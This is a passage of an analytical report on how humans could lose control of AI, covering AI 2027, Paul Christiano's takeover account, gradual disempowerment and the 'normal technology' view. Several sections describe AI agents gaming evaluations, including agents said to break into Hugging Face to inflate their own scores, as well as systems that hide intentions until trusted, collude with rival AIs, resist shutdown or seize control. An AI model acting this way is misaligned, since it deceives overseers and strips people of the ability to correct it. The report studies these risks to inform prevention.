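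One target is beating China to human-level AI. The team quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the US would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell its AI to China or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up, and the goal of "winning the race" leaves that choice open. Another target is retraining displaced workers, which helped in earlier periods of automation but may not help if AI can also do the new jobs.

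An emergency shutdown system shows how the test works on a proposal that sounds sensible. In *AI 2027*, officials agree in August to install one in data centres, to use if anyone detects something suspicious. Two months later the safety team has suspicious evidence, and in the race ending the committee votes to carry on anyway. The proposal would need a rule about how much evidence is enough to trigger a shutdown, and probably a way to address the fear of China.

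The test has limits, some of which the team admits. A policy can pass and still be bad. The result also depends on which story people use. The team argues that making companies liable for harm wouldn't help at the crisis point in *AI 2027*, but liability might work well in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The team accepts this and considers such disagreements useful because they let people argue about which future is more plausible. A reader also objected that governments often act on pride or whim. The team replies that actors in a story can depart from their interests, but the writer should explain why.

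### When a story persuades too well

People tend to judge events they can easily imagine as more likely, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writers can make this mistake after describing one future in great detail. Readers face a similar problem called anchoring, or fixing on an initial estimate, and Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that this is more likely when people plan from a single scenario.

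*AI 2027* was especially likely to have this effect. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the other authors' text to make it engaging, hoping to make their timeline of three to five years "feel plausible". The authors wrote as confidently about 2029, where they were guessing what a superintelligence would do, as about 2026, where they were extending trends. In November 2025 they added a note to the website clarifying that they didn't know when human-level AI would arrive and that their median estimates were later than 2027.

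As precautions, the team published its forecasting models, marked where its uncertainty grew, and offered $100 for each error readers found and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. These help people who check the research, but a policymaker who reads only the story will mostly remember the plot. In its policy work, the team tries more openly to persuade. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the team had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

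Readers can protect themselves by writing down the probability they give the outcome before and after reading the story. If the number has gone up a lot, they should be able to point to the fact or argument that changed their mind. If they can't, they were probably responding to the storytelling.

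## Trajectories in which AI systems take control

The bad ending of *AI 2027* depends on a stolen model, a close race and a committee vote. Other writers reach a similar outcome without any of these, so planners need to know what a takeover requires in any scenario. The 2026 International AI Safety Report provides a useful starting list of three factors: the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and the opportunity. A takeover needs all three at once, so people can prevent it by removing any one.

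Paul Christiano's Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, are the fullest recent account of how the three could come together. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for ways to make AI do what its developers intend, and he helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself. He introduced a 2023 talk on the same subject, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, with a warning that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end".

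Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth in the way that people do now. A US president would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen is to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during or soon after the change, but he would still call it a takeover if everyone survived, because people would no longer govern themselves. This definition is narrower than most definitions of losing control. The hypothetical agent that copies itself around the world and sends spam would not meet it, because the copies don't decide anything important, even though nobody can remove them.

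### Where the tendency might come from

Christiano concedes that a conflict between people and programs they wrote would be peculiar. His explanation starts from the problem that developers can reward only what they can measure. Training reinforces whatever earned a high score, including tricks the graders missed. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares the model to a pupil who gets hold of the answers instead of learning the material. In Christiano's account, enough training of this kind produces a model that pursues the high score and treats the work as one way of getting it, so it could come into conflict with people without hating them.

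Penalties for cheating may not solve this, because graders can only penalise the cheating they notice. Suppose a model can solve a hard task honestly 40% of the time. A crude cheat earns full marks if the graders miss it and nothing if they catch it, and they catch half. Cheating then earns 50% on average and honest work 40%, so training favours cheating. If the graders improve and catch 70% of crude cheats, cheating earns 30% and training favours honest work. But a subtler cheat that they catch only 10% of the time would earn 90%, and training would favour it once the model happened to try it. Christiano says that models penalised for cheating do sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

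His main evidence is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he told his audience that the agents found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks, then worked out that the evaluators would penalise cheating if they noticed it. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them, and in less than a week they were giving themselves high scores.

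Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, except that the agents would also see people as obstacles to overcome and want to take over completely. The incident is strong evidence that current training can produce agents that seek scores by forbidden means. It is much weaker evidence for these two additional traits, which account for most of the difference between cheating on a test and seizing power.

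Better training could break this condition. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said that fixing loopholes in tasks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He added that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that his own centre is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail, and that he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

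### From high scores to power

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes how an aim as narrow as a high score could lead an AI system to take control. If a task is difficult enough, the surest way to score well is to take over the grading. People would reverse this if they found out, so the system also has a reason to hide it, and perhaps to compromise the whole company. Outsiders could still step in, which gives it a reason to extend its control. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, in which systems with very different goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference.

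Speaking in Toronto, Christiano asked what would happen if the July failure occurred again with the systems of 2028. In the later stages he described, the systems would prefer that people were distracted, that fewer were paying attention, or that they relied on equipment that had already been hacked. AI might then take control of one company, spread over the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, with each gain making the next easier, until it had displaced humanity.

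Mowshowitz, who broadly shares Christiano's worries, lists several ways the sequence could stop. The AI could get its reward and lose interest in controlling anything else. It could decide that going further was too risky, or develop an aim broader than the score and perhaps better. People could also notice while it was still practical to undo the damage. He thinks much of the disagreement arises because many people won't believe that an incident like July's could escalate.

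The risk of an AI system taking control depends heavily on whether its goal has a natural end. An agent that aims only for full marks on one test has nothing left to do once it gets them, but an agent that aims to keep its marks from being corrected has to guard against everyone who might correct them, for as long as they are able to. Christiano told BetaKit that incidents so far had caused "very small-scale harms", but that the same failures might be irreversible in very powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks. That fits the argument, because training on many long tasks seems more likely to produce a general drive to succeed than an interest in one test, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

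### What the systems would have to be able to do

AI systems that want control would also need the ability to take it. Christiano expects them to have the advantage in hacking, politics and persuasion, operating drones and robots, and developing new weapons. He said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything, think far faster and pursue their goals relentlessly (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). A country facing them would be like a small army fighting a much larger one that could also plan faster.

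He thinks this could come soon because AI is starting to do AI research. One of his examples is a benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours, made by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), AI did less than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now does around 40%. Another is mathematics, where he believes AI made more progress in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly.

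The comparison has limits, some of which Christiano acknowledges. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, because testing an idea for training a model often requires an experiment that uses a lot of computing, whereas checking a proof takes little. The ability to complete a ten-hour freelance job is also far short of the ability to overpower a government.

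Better evidence exists, but outsiders can't check all of it. Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data, which METR could not publish, on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Christiano told Patel that the pace of progress seemed to have roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, and that METR thought the private data supported this. Mowshowitz thought anyone would have expected this result, since it matched public trends and what company employees had been saying.

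If progress slowed for long enough, developers could catch up on safety before systems became this capable. Christiano accepts that AI can't keep improving at the present pace indefinitely, but he sees no evidence that it will slow within four years and thinks ten more years of progress are reasonably likely.

### Why people might not switch them off

The third condition is that AI systems have access to things that matter and people do not take that access away in time. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports several reasons Christiano gives for thinking that shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds. A capable system could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then took drastic action, someone watching the news might not know whether the AI was the problem or whether the government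 or the technology companies were abusing it, so officials would be asking for support while people still disagreed about what had happened.

Officials might also have little proof to show a sceptical public if a system behaved well in every test. Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

Competition would discourage companies and countries from switching off their best AI systems, because those that did would lose the benefits while their rivals kept theirs. Developers can tell themselves that someone else will carry on if they stop, which Christiano thinks could create a "race to the bottom". He is particularly worried that the US might conclude that continuing was unsafe only after an adversary had obtained the technology. Policymakers would then have to choose between continuing development they considered dangerous and stopping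 while another country went ahead.

Theft makes an AI takeover more likely. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies isn't strong enough, so a company that held back a dangerous model could still lose it or the methods for building it. Mowshowitz thinks nobody could protect a model from a determined state if the model ran on the big commercial cloud services and across much of the world's computing hardware, but that a model kept inside the company would be safer. He also thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up by ordinary means, even if the top American companies paused for a substantial period.

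Most of these obstacles don't require the AI to do anything. Companies could fail to switch off a dangerous system because of commercial pressure, weak evidence and fear of foreign rivals, long before it had the ability to stir up confusion. The third condition is therefore easier to believe than the other two, but people can also work on it now. Governments could decide in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, and hospitals could practise running without AI. Christiano proposes slowing down immediately, by not training bigger models, until companies have the means to slow down later.

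### Fast or slow, one system or many

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, by Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin, compares Christiano's account of takeover with the others that existed in 2021. It sorts them by speed (whether capability jumps suddenly, much faster than past trends would suggest), number (whether one AI system takes over or many do), and cause (how the systems came to have the wrong goals). In outer misalignment, the developers chose a bad objective and the system pursues it. In inner misalignment, the system ends training with goals that differ from the objective.

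| Scenario | Speed | Number | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, outer version | Fast | One | A system told to maximise production does exactly that |
| Brain in a box, inner version | Fast | One | Training leaves the system with a different goal |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Systems pursue bad objectives and divide up the Earth between them |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | Systems pursue what is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes |
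| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | Training leaves systems seeking influence |

In part 1 of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), no system ever sets out to seize power, so the story borders on gradual disempowerment. In part 2, systems that seek influence behave well while that serves them, until a shock sets off failures in many of them at once. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single project could gain a decisive lead even if progress was gradual.

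The race ending of *AI 2027* and the UK's Take-Off scenario are both fast scenarios in which training leaves a system with unintended goals. Christiano's lectures also describe a fast scenario, although Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, they are remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. The cause in the lectures is harder to classify, because a grader that rewards well-hidden cheating is a badly chosen objective, but a system that seizes a company to protect its score has gone beyond anything the grader rewarded.

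Each variable affects which precautions would help. If capability jumps, people have to prepare before the jump. If many systems are involved, shutting down one of them will not be enough. Better objectives would prevent outer misalignment, whereas inner misalignment requires a way to find out what goals a model is actually pursuing.

The list covers only stories already written. Clarke also ran a survey asking researchers for the odds of five disaster scenarios, three involving takeovers and the other two war and misuse. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* reports that respondents gave a median of 20% to "Other" and that their median confidence in their answers was 2 out of 7. Among other possibilities, they suggested a failure between automated systems, which is hard to place in a table about each system's goals.

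### The system that waits

In the slowest kind of deliberate takeover, a misaligned system does nothing unusual for years. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* describes a company that sees some worrying signs, spends six extra weeks on safety work and releases its model anyway. The model behaves like today's models. People give it most jobs because it does them well, and robots gradually replace factory workers and soldiers. By the time robots outnumber people, AI runs the economy and the armed forces and no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

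This version depends mostly on people continuing to hand over work for years, including military work, without keeping the ability to take it back, while the AI waits. The system's aims also have to survive every round of retraining, and its successors have to share them or strike a deal with it. A single defector or a better method for reading a model's reasoning could expose the plan at any time. The scenario's main strength is that it doesn't need a sudden jump in capability or any new science, so sceptics who rule out the faster versions still have to answer it.

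### Rival systems

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain's two American rivals are a month behind. It tests whether an AI takeover depends on one company being far ahead, as OpenBrain is in the original story.

Close competition between AI companies could help people keep control. Each company would gain from exposing a dangerous system at another, and its own AI could help look for evidence. A misaligned system would also have to contend with systems as capable as itself, a check that people alone could not provide. But a company a month ahead of its rivals can't stop for three months of safety tests without losing its lead, so competition would also make each company less willing to pause.

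The systems might also make a deal with each other, as the American and Chinese systems do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Clarke and Martin's flash economy scenario ends with a similar deal. People would then face an alliance instead of the competition that was supposed to protect them. Even if the systems kept fighting, people might not control the winner.

### Would other AI systems defend people?

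Prakash Narayanan, an investor turned commentator, thinks rivalry among AI systems is enough to prevent disaster. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he calls AI a multiplayer game in which no single system can take control of the future. The argument is strongest if the systems fail independently. If ten rival systems watch each other and each has an independent 30% chance of wanting to escape control, all ten will want to in about one case in 170,000.

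But companies use similar training methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. If a flaw in those methods affects every system, the chance that all ten fail together could be as high as 30%. One loyal system may not be enough either, because it would have to be strong enough to stop the others and its owners would have to believe its warnings. Diversity would therefore matter more than the number of competitors, and a government that wanted to use AI systems as a defence against others would want some trained in very different ways. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether people could bargain with some AI systems against the others.

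### Would power and money run out?

Narayanan also compares the disaster scenario to a "perpetual motion machine", because somebody has to pay for every data centre and an AI with no customers would soon lose its computers. Astral Codex Ten raises a physical version of this problem. A system that killed everyone at once would soon stop running, because nobody would be left to operate the power stations and data centres. That would deter it unless it was indifferent to its own survival.

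This is a good argument against sudden extinction. Automation on the scale that the patient AI needs would also take time. A million robots would have to double about 13 times to outnumber the world's roughly 8 billion people, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year, or six and a half at one every six months. Factories, mines and power lines would have to grow at the same rate, and people would see it happening.

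The argument is less effective against Christiano's kind of takeover, in which AI decides what happens but need not do all the work. Dictators depend on power-station workers who are not free to overrule them. An AI system that controlled companies and had human allies could keep those workers in their jobs and pay them. Its need for money doesn't protect people much either if it earns that money. In the version where the AI is patient, customers willingly pay for every data centre because the AI is useful.

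### Do models have lasting aims?

To take control, an AI needs a goal that lasts long enough to plan around, and it isn't obvious that current models have one. A model usually handles one task and then starts fresh on the next, and its developers replace it within months. An agent that cheats on a test may only be finding the easiest way to complete its task. If so, Mowshowitz's first way out, in which the AI gets its reward and stops, could be what usually happens.

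*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and to have the wrong goals. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building such systems. It also argues that capability won't stop at human level, citing Go, where AI went from losing to the worst professionals to beating the best within a year. The Go example supports the claim about capability better than the claim about goals, since a program can beat everyone at Go without having any goals outside the game.

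The stronger reply is that companies want to sell agents that can work on a project for several weeks. Customers will want such an agent to remember the goal, work around problems and not give up. Developers will train for that persistence, and an agent that has it will hold at least some aims for weeks. The July agents pursued better scores for days across many separate copies, so an aim can also outlast any one copy. It is still unknown how far this persistence carries over from a project to a permanent wish for power, and this may be the weakest part of the case for takeover.

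### Would people get a second chance?

Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, expects AI to cause security failures serious enough to make people act. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he told Shapira that "bad things can happen without it being extinction" and that people can then stop whatever caused them. Shapira replied that he couldn't see who at the AI companies could shut the AI down in an emergency. Korman thought that someone at another company might raise the alarm, and that the US president could bomb the data centres if necessary.

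The July incident supports both of them. People stopped the agents, but only after the attack had reached another company. Korman's argument assumes that the next failure will not be much worse than the last. Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which might leave time for one warning but no time to act on it. If progress is slower, Korman is probably right that people would get several warnings.

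Astral Codex Ten argues that people would have to stop every AI takeover attempt for as long as humanity exists, while an AI would have to succeed only once. A 1% risk each year would add up to a 63% risk over a century. But the yearly risk could fall, because people would learn what to fix from each failed attempt. An AI that failed could also lose its access for good, so it may get only one attempt while people can still shut it down.

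## Trajectories in which control erodes slowly, is regained or holds

An AI takeover requires systems that try to take control. Even without such systems, people could lose control by handing over work and decisions until they can no longer take them back. They could also lose control of one important system for a few days and then regain it, or keep control throughout, as they have with electricity.

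### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions can't run without people. An employer who treats staff badly enough loses them, and even a dictator needs guards who turn up for work. People easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has lived in a society without it.

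The economy is the simplest case of control eroding slowly. US workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. If AI does most of the work, less money will reach workers, and companies will have less reason to make things for them.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new tasks too. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. Several years of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

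People can also lose influence while getting richer. Suppose the economy grows by 10% a year for 20 years while people's incomes grow by 2%. People end up about 49% richer, but if they began with 60% of all income, their share falls to about 13%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

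Culture depends on people too. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with it, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea might spread without healthy people to pass it on. "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, is a small early example. In 2023 users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, which put the persona into the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, would slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

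### One government, stage by stage

An imaginary democracy that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages and household spending helps illustrate Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states. It starts using AI in its tax and benefits offices because the systems are cheap, work all night and apply the rules consistently. Neighbouring countries do the same, and ministers don't want to fall behind. Officials still check the decisions, and citizens notice shorter queues.

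In this scenario, AI replaces much of the workforce over the next decade, and the companies that run it come to pay most of the tax. Governments have historically funded schools and widened the vote partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. The government in the scenario would lose little revenue if its schools got worse. It resembles a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil money and tends to be less answerable to its citizens.

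The government then automates the police and the army. A human army limits a government because its soldiers come from the population and may turn against rulers who harm it. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. A loyal automated army would do neither, and AI surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it began.

Finally, AI systems draft most laws and advise the judges. The law becomes so complicated that members of parliament need another AI system to explain it. Elections still take place on time, crime is low and public services are good, but citizens can't easily tell whether their votes change anything. In the absolute version, the state treats human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk and gradually eliminates them.

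In the first stage, a minister can hire more officials. In the second, voters can elect a government that taxes and spends differently, although strikes have lost most of their force. The third stage is probably the most important, because until then a government that ignores its voters cannot be sure its soldiers would obey it. If a country automated its army first, its people would lose this protection while they were still paying most of the taxes.

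### Why one institution might not rescue another

Governments could repair some of the economic damage by taxing AI companies and paying every adult an income. But citizens would then depend on payments that the government could threaten to stop, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". A government that protected people from manipulative AI media would likewise gain more power over what they see.

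Influence can also spread harm from one institution to another. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence public policy and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies have similar reasons to influence policy and public attitudes. Making each AI system obedient would not solve the problem, because every system involved might be following its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. Each limit means giving up some benefit, and countries that don't adopt it may become richer and stronger. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control.

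Some remedies carry risks of their own. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) rejects even a comfortable future controlled by AI or a few unelected people. It is therefore wary of remedies that give more control to a "good" AI, reduce competition between AI companies or restrict advanced AI to a few people.

### Is the slow loss plausible?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual disempowerment, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters because recessions, wars, changes of government or public anger might interrupt a process that takes decades. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition restarts the process, since a country that stops will see others pull ahead.

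The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still answer to them if its institutions are strong. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and the worry is that a state with AI might not need them in any of these roles.

People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs, however, were people with their own reasons to keep society liveable.

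The objection I find hardest to dismiss on the merits is that obedient AI could help people keep control.

If the systems do what people ask, voters could ask them which laws would reduce voters' influence and how to prevent that. Kulveit and colleagues suggest something similar as one of their remedies, AI delegates that would represent people's interests. This would work only if people asked while they could still act on the answer, and if acting on it didn't harm their country too much.

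### Getting what people can measure

In the first half of *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano describes a slow loss of control that begins with the targets people give to AI. People can fairly easily find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her is much harder, because they can't quickly measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since it lets people try a huge number of strategies for anything they can measure.

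Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year, victims report 60% of them, and the police use an AI system to reduce reported crime. Better patrols would prevent a tenth of the crimes and cut reports from 6,000 to 5,400. A long, confusing form that deterred a quarter of the victims who would have reported would prevent no crimes but cut reports to 4,500, so a system that tries both will choose the form.

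For a while, people would notice tricks like this and improve the targets. Christiano thinks that as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to correct the targets, and that this AI would have measurable targets of its own. Investors would own shares in profitable companies, but advisers would manipulate them into thinking they were influencing the world. Most people might never agree that something had gone wrong, because looking prosperous is also easy to measure.

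In Kulveit and colleagues' version, institutions could drift away from people even if every AI system did honest work without gaming its targets, whereas Christiano's scenario depends on people continuing to accept bad measurements. Police forces and companies already manipulate figures, but auditors, journalists and victims often find out, and AI could help them do so. Christiano concedes that people would have legitimate arguments about whether AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, which makes his scenario more believable but harder to test.

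### A blackout that people can repair

In 2025, the RAND researchers Kalra and Boudreaux described a more limited loss of control, in which an AI system running a power grid pursues the wrong target and causes blackouts. Grid operators have to keep voltage and frequency within safe limits even if a large power station suddenly stops. Otherwise, according to CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, instability can lead to cascading failures and widespread blackouts.

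Suppose demand on a grid is 50 gigawatts (GW) and its largest power station supplies 3 GW, so the operators keep 3 GW in reserve. The grid company puts an AI system in charge and rewards it for low costs and few recorded faults. No large station failed in the period its training data covers, so the system treats the reserve as waste and cuts it to 1 GW. Costs fall for two years. Then the largest station stops on a cold evening, leaving the grid 2 GW short. The frequency drops, other stations disconnect to protect themselves, and much of the country loses power within minutes.

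Engineers switch the AI system off. They start the few stations that need no outside power and reconnect the grid piece by piece over the next two days. If the damage were great enough, this would be what Apollo Research calls bounded loss of control.

Recovery works in this example because people still know how to run the grid without AI. Several ordinary changes could remove that ability:

- The engineers who have practised a restart retire, and the company doesn't replace them.
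- New control rooms let staff operate equipment only through the AI system.
- Neighbouring grids, which might have lent power, use the same system and have cut their reserves too.
- The AI system balances so many batteries and solar farms that the grid grows to 60 GW, when people working by hand could manage only 40 GW.

In the last case, switching the system off would cut off a third of demand, so managers might leave it running even after a blackout. None of these changes requires the system to resist.

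In the second half of *What Failure Looks Like*, a shock such as a war or a cyberattack causes a much larger failure, and people depend on too many of the failing systems to recover. Christiano also points out that a society that is good at fixing small failures may never have the medium-sized one that would persuade it to reduce its dependence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of lesser disruptions that weakens society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) uses Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly," for this pattern.

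A sceptic could reply that no sensible grid company would let an AI system choose its own reserve. A simple program that the AI couldn't change could have kept the reserve at 3 GW or more, and the blackout would not have happened.

### Control that holds

Safeguards of this kind are central to *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They describe this as the median outcome but don't attach probabilities to it.

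They argue that change will be slow because a new method takes time to come into wide use after it is invented. Factories had electricity for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, the gains still barely showed in the statistics. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of the pace of adoption in 2026.

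Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep becoming more capable, but think people can stop it from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They doubt that a person should approve every action, because a busy reviewer will approve almost anything and a company that reviews carefully will lose business to a less safe competitor. They prefer regular audits, live monitoring, and systems that default to a safe state when they malfunction. They also think agents should have access only to what they need, and that people should be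 able to reverse agents' actions. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.

They also think that careless companies tend to fail. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media went differently, because people couldn't easily trace harm to a product and regulators were slow to act.

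Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction proves wrong, it could count against their view. They don't think experiments on charitable donations settle the question of persuasion, since people often give to charity willingly.

### Objections to the normal view

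Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system has to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This process can catch systems that misbehave openly, but a system that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals. However, the July 2026 incident suggests that developers can deploy agents before solving it.

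The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to concluding from gradual impacts that AI is normal technology. Impacts might be gradual only at first, and the early years would look the same whether or not the pace later increased.

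Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI, which they say needs deeper analysis. This is a large gap, because an automated army is what makes the hypothetical state described by Kulveit and colleagues so hard to reverse.

A future in which AI is a normal technology could still be bad. Narayanan and Kapoor list growing inequality, mass surveillance and democratic decline among its risks, and blame the way people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues worry about much the same incentives, but the two groups disagree about whether people will still be needed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to new work even if AI eventually does every task they do today, and think the harm is unlikely to be existential. In a September 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they should have made clearer that resilience, the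 ability to adapt to the unexpected, also matters for slow, diffuse risks.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* co-authors. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

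Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. Most existing benchmarks might be saturated by 2027 or 2028, yet in 2029 AI might still sometimes fail to book a flight.

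They wrote that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. They supported independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about what holds AI back. They think strong AGI would need long experience in the real world, which would limit its speed, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* considers it more likely than not that AI will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. It also expects other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

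Some of the agreement is almost true by definition, because strong AGI adapts to new work better than people do and its arrival would clearly be abnormal. The essay also said that AI before strong AGI could not operate autonomously for long periods, a claim that looks weaker after agents spent days attacking Hugging Face. The agreement about critical systems is more useful, because it would rule out giving today's AI control of a power grid, whichever side is right about the 2030s.

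### Are slow losses easier to reverse?

A slow loss of control gives people more elections, more failures to learn from and more time to train replacements. But their ability to go back to working without AI can shrink over the same period. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 officials who could run it without AI, and 8% of them retire each year without being replaced. After nine years 472 are left, and after ten, 434. If running the agency by hand takes 450 people, it loses that ability during the tenth year. Payments still go out that year, and nobody outside the agency sees any difference.

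Boudreaux, in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), warns that people might lose the ability to shape their future without any clear, dramatic sign. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many of the decision-makers whose agreement settles an issue are still human. They also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, and to keep the expertise to do so. The benefits agency could check by processing one week's payments by hand each year, and would then discover the problem while it still had former officials to call on.

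People may notice that they are losing control and still be unable to regain it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them if they tried to take the work back. Slow losses of control are therefore probably easier to reverse than fast ones in the early years, when people have the least reason to try, but may be just as hard to reverse later.

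The table compares these trajectories with the takeovers. Its entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Trajectory | Speed | Cause | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | Months to a few years | A misaligned system gains a decisive lead | Early signs are ambiguous, and the end is obvious | Very low once it succeeds |
| Takeover by systems that wait | Years to decades | Misaligned systems behave well until people depend on them | Low until they act | Good until AI runs the economy and the army |
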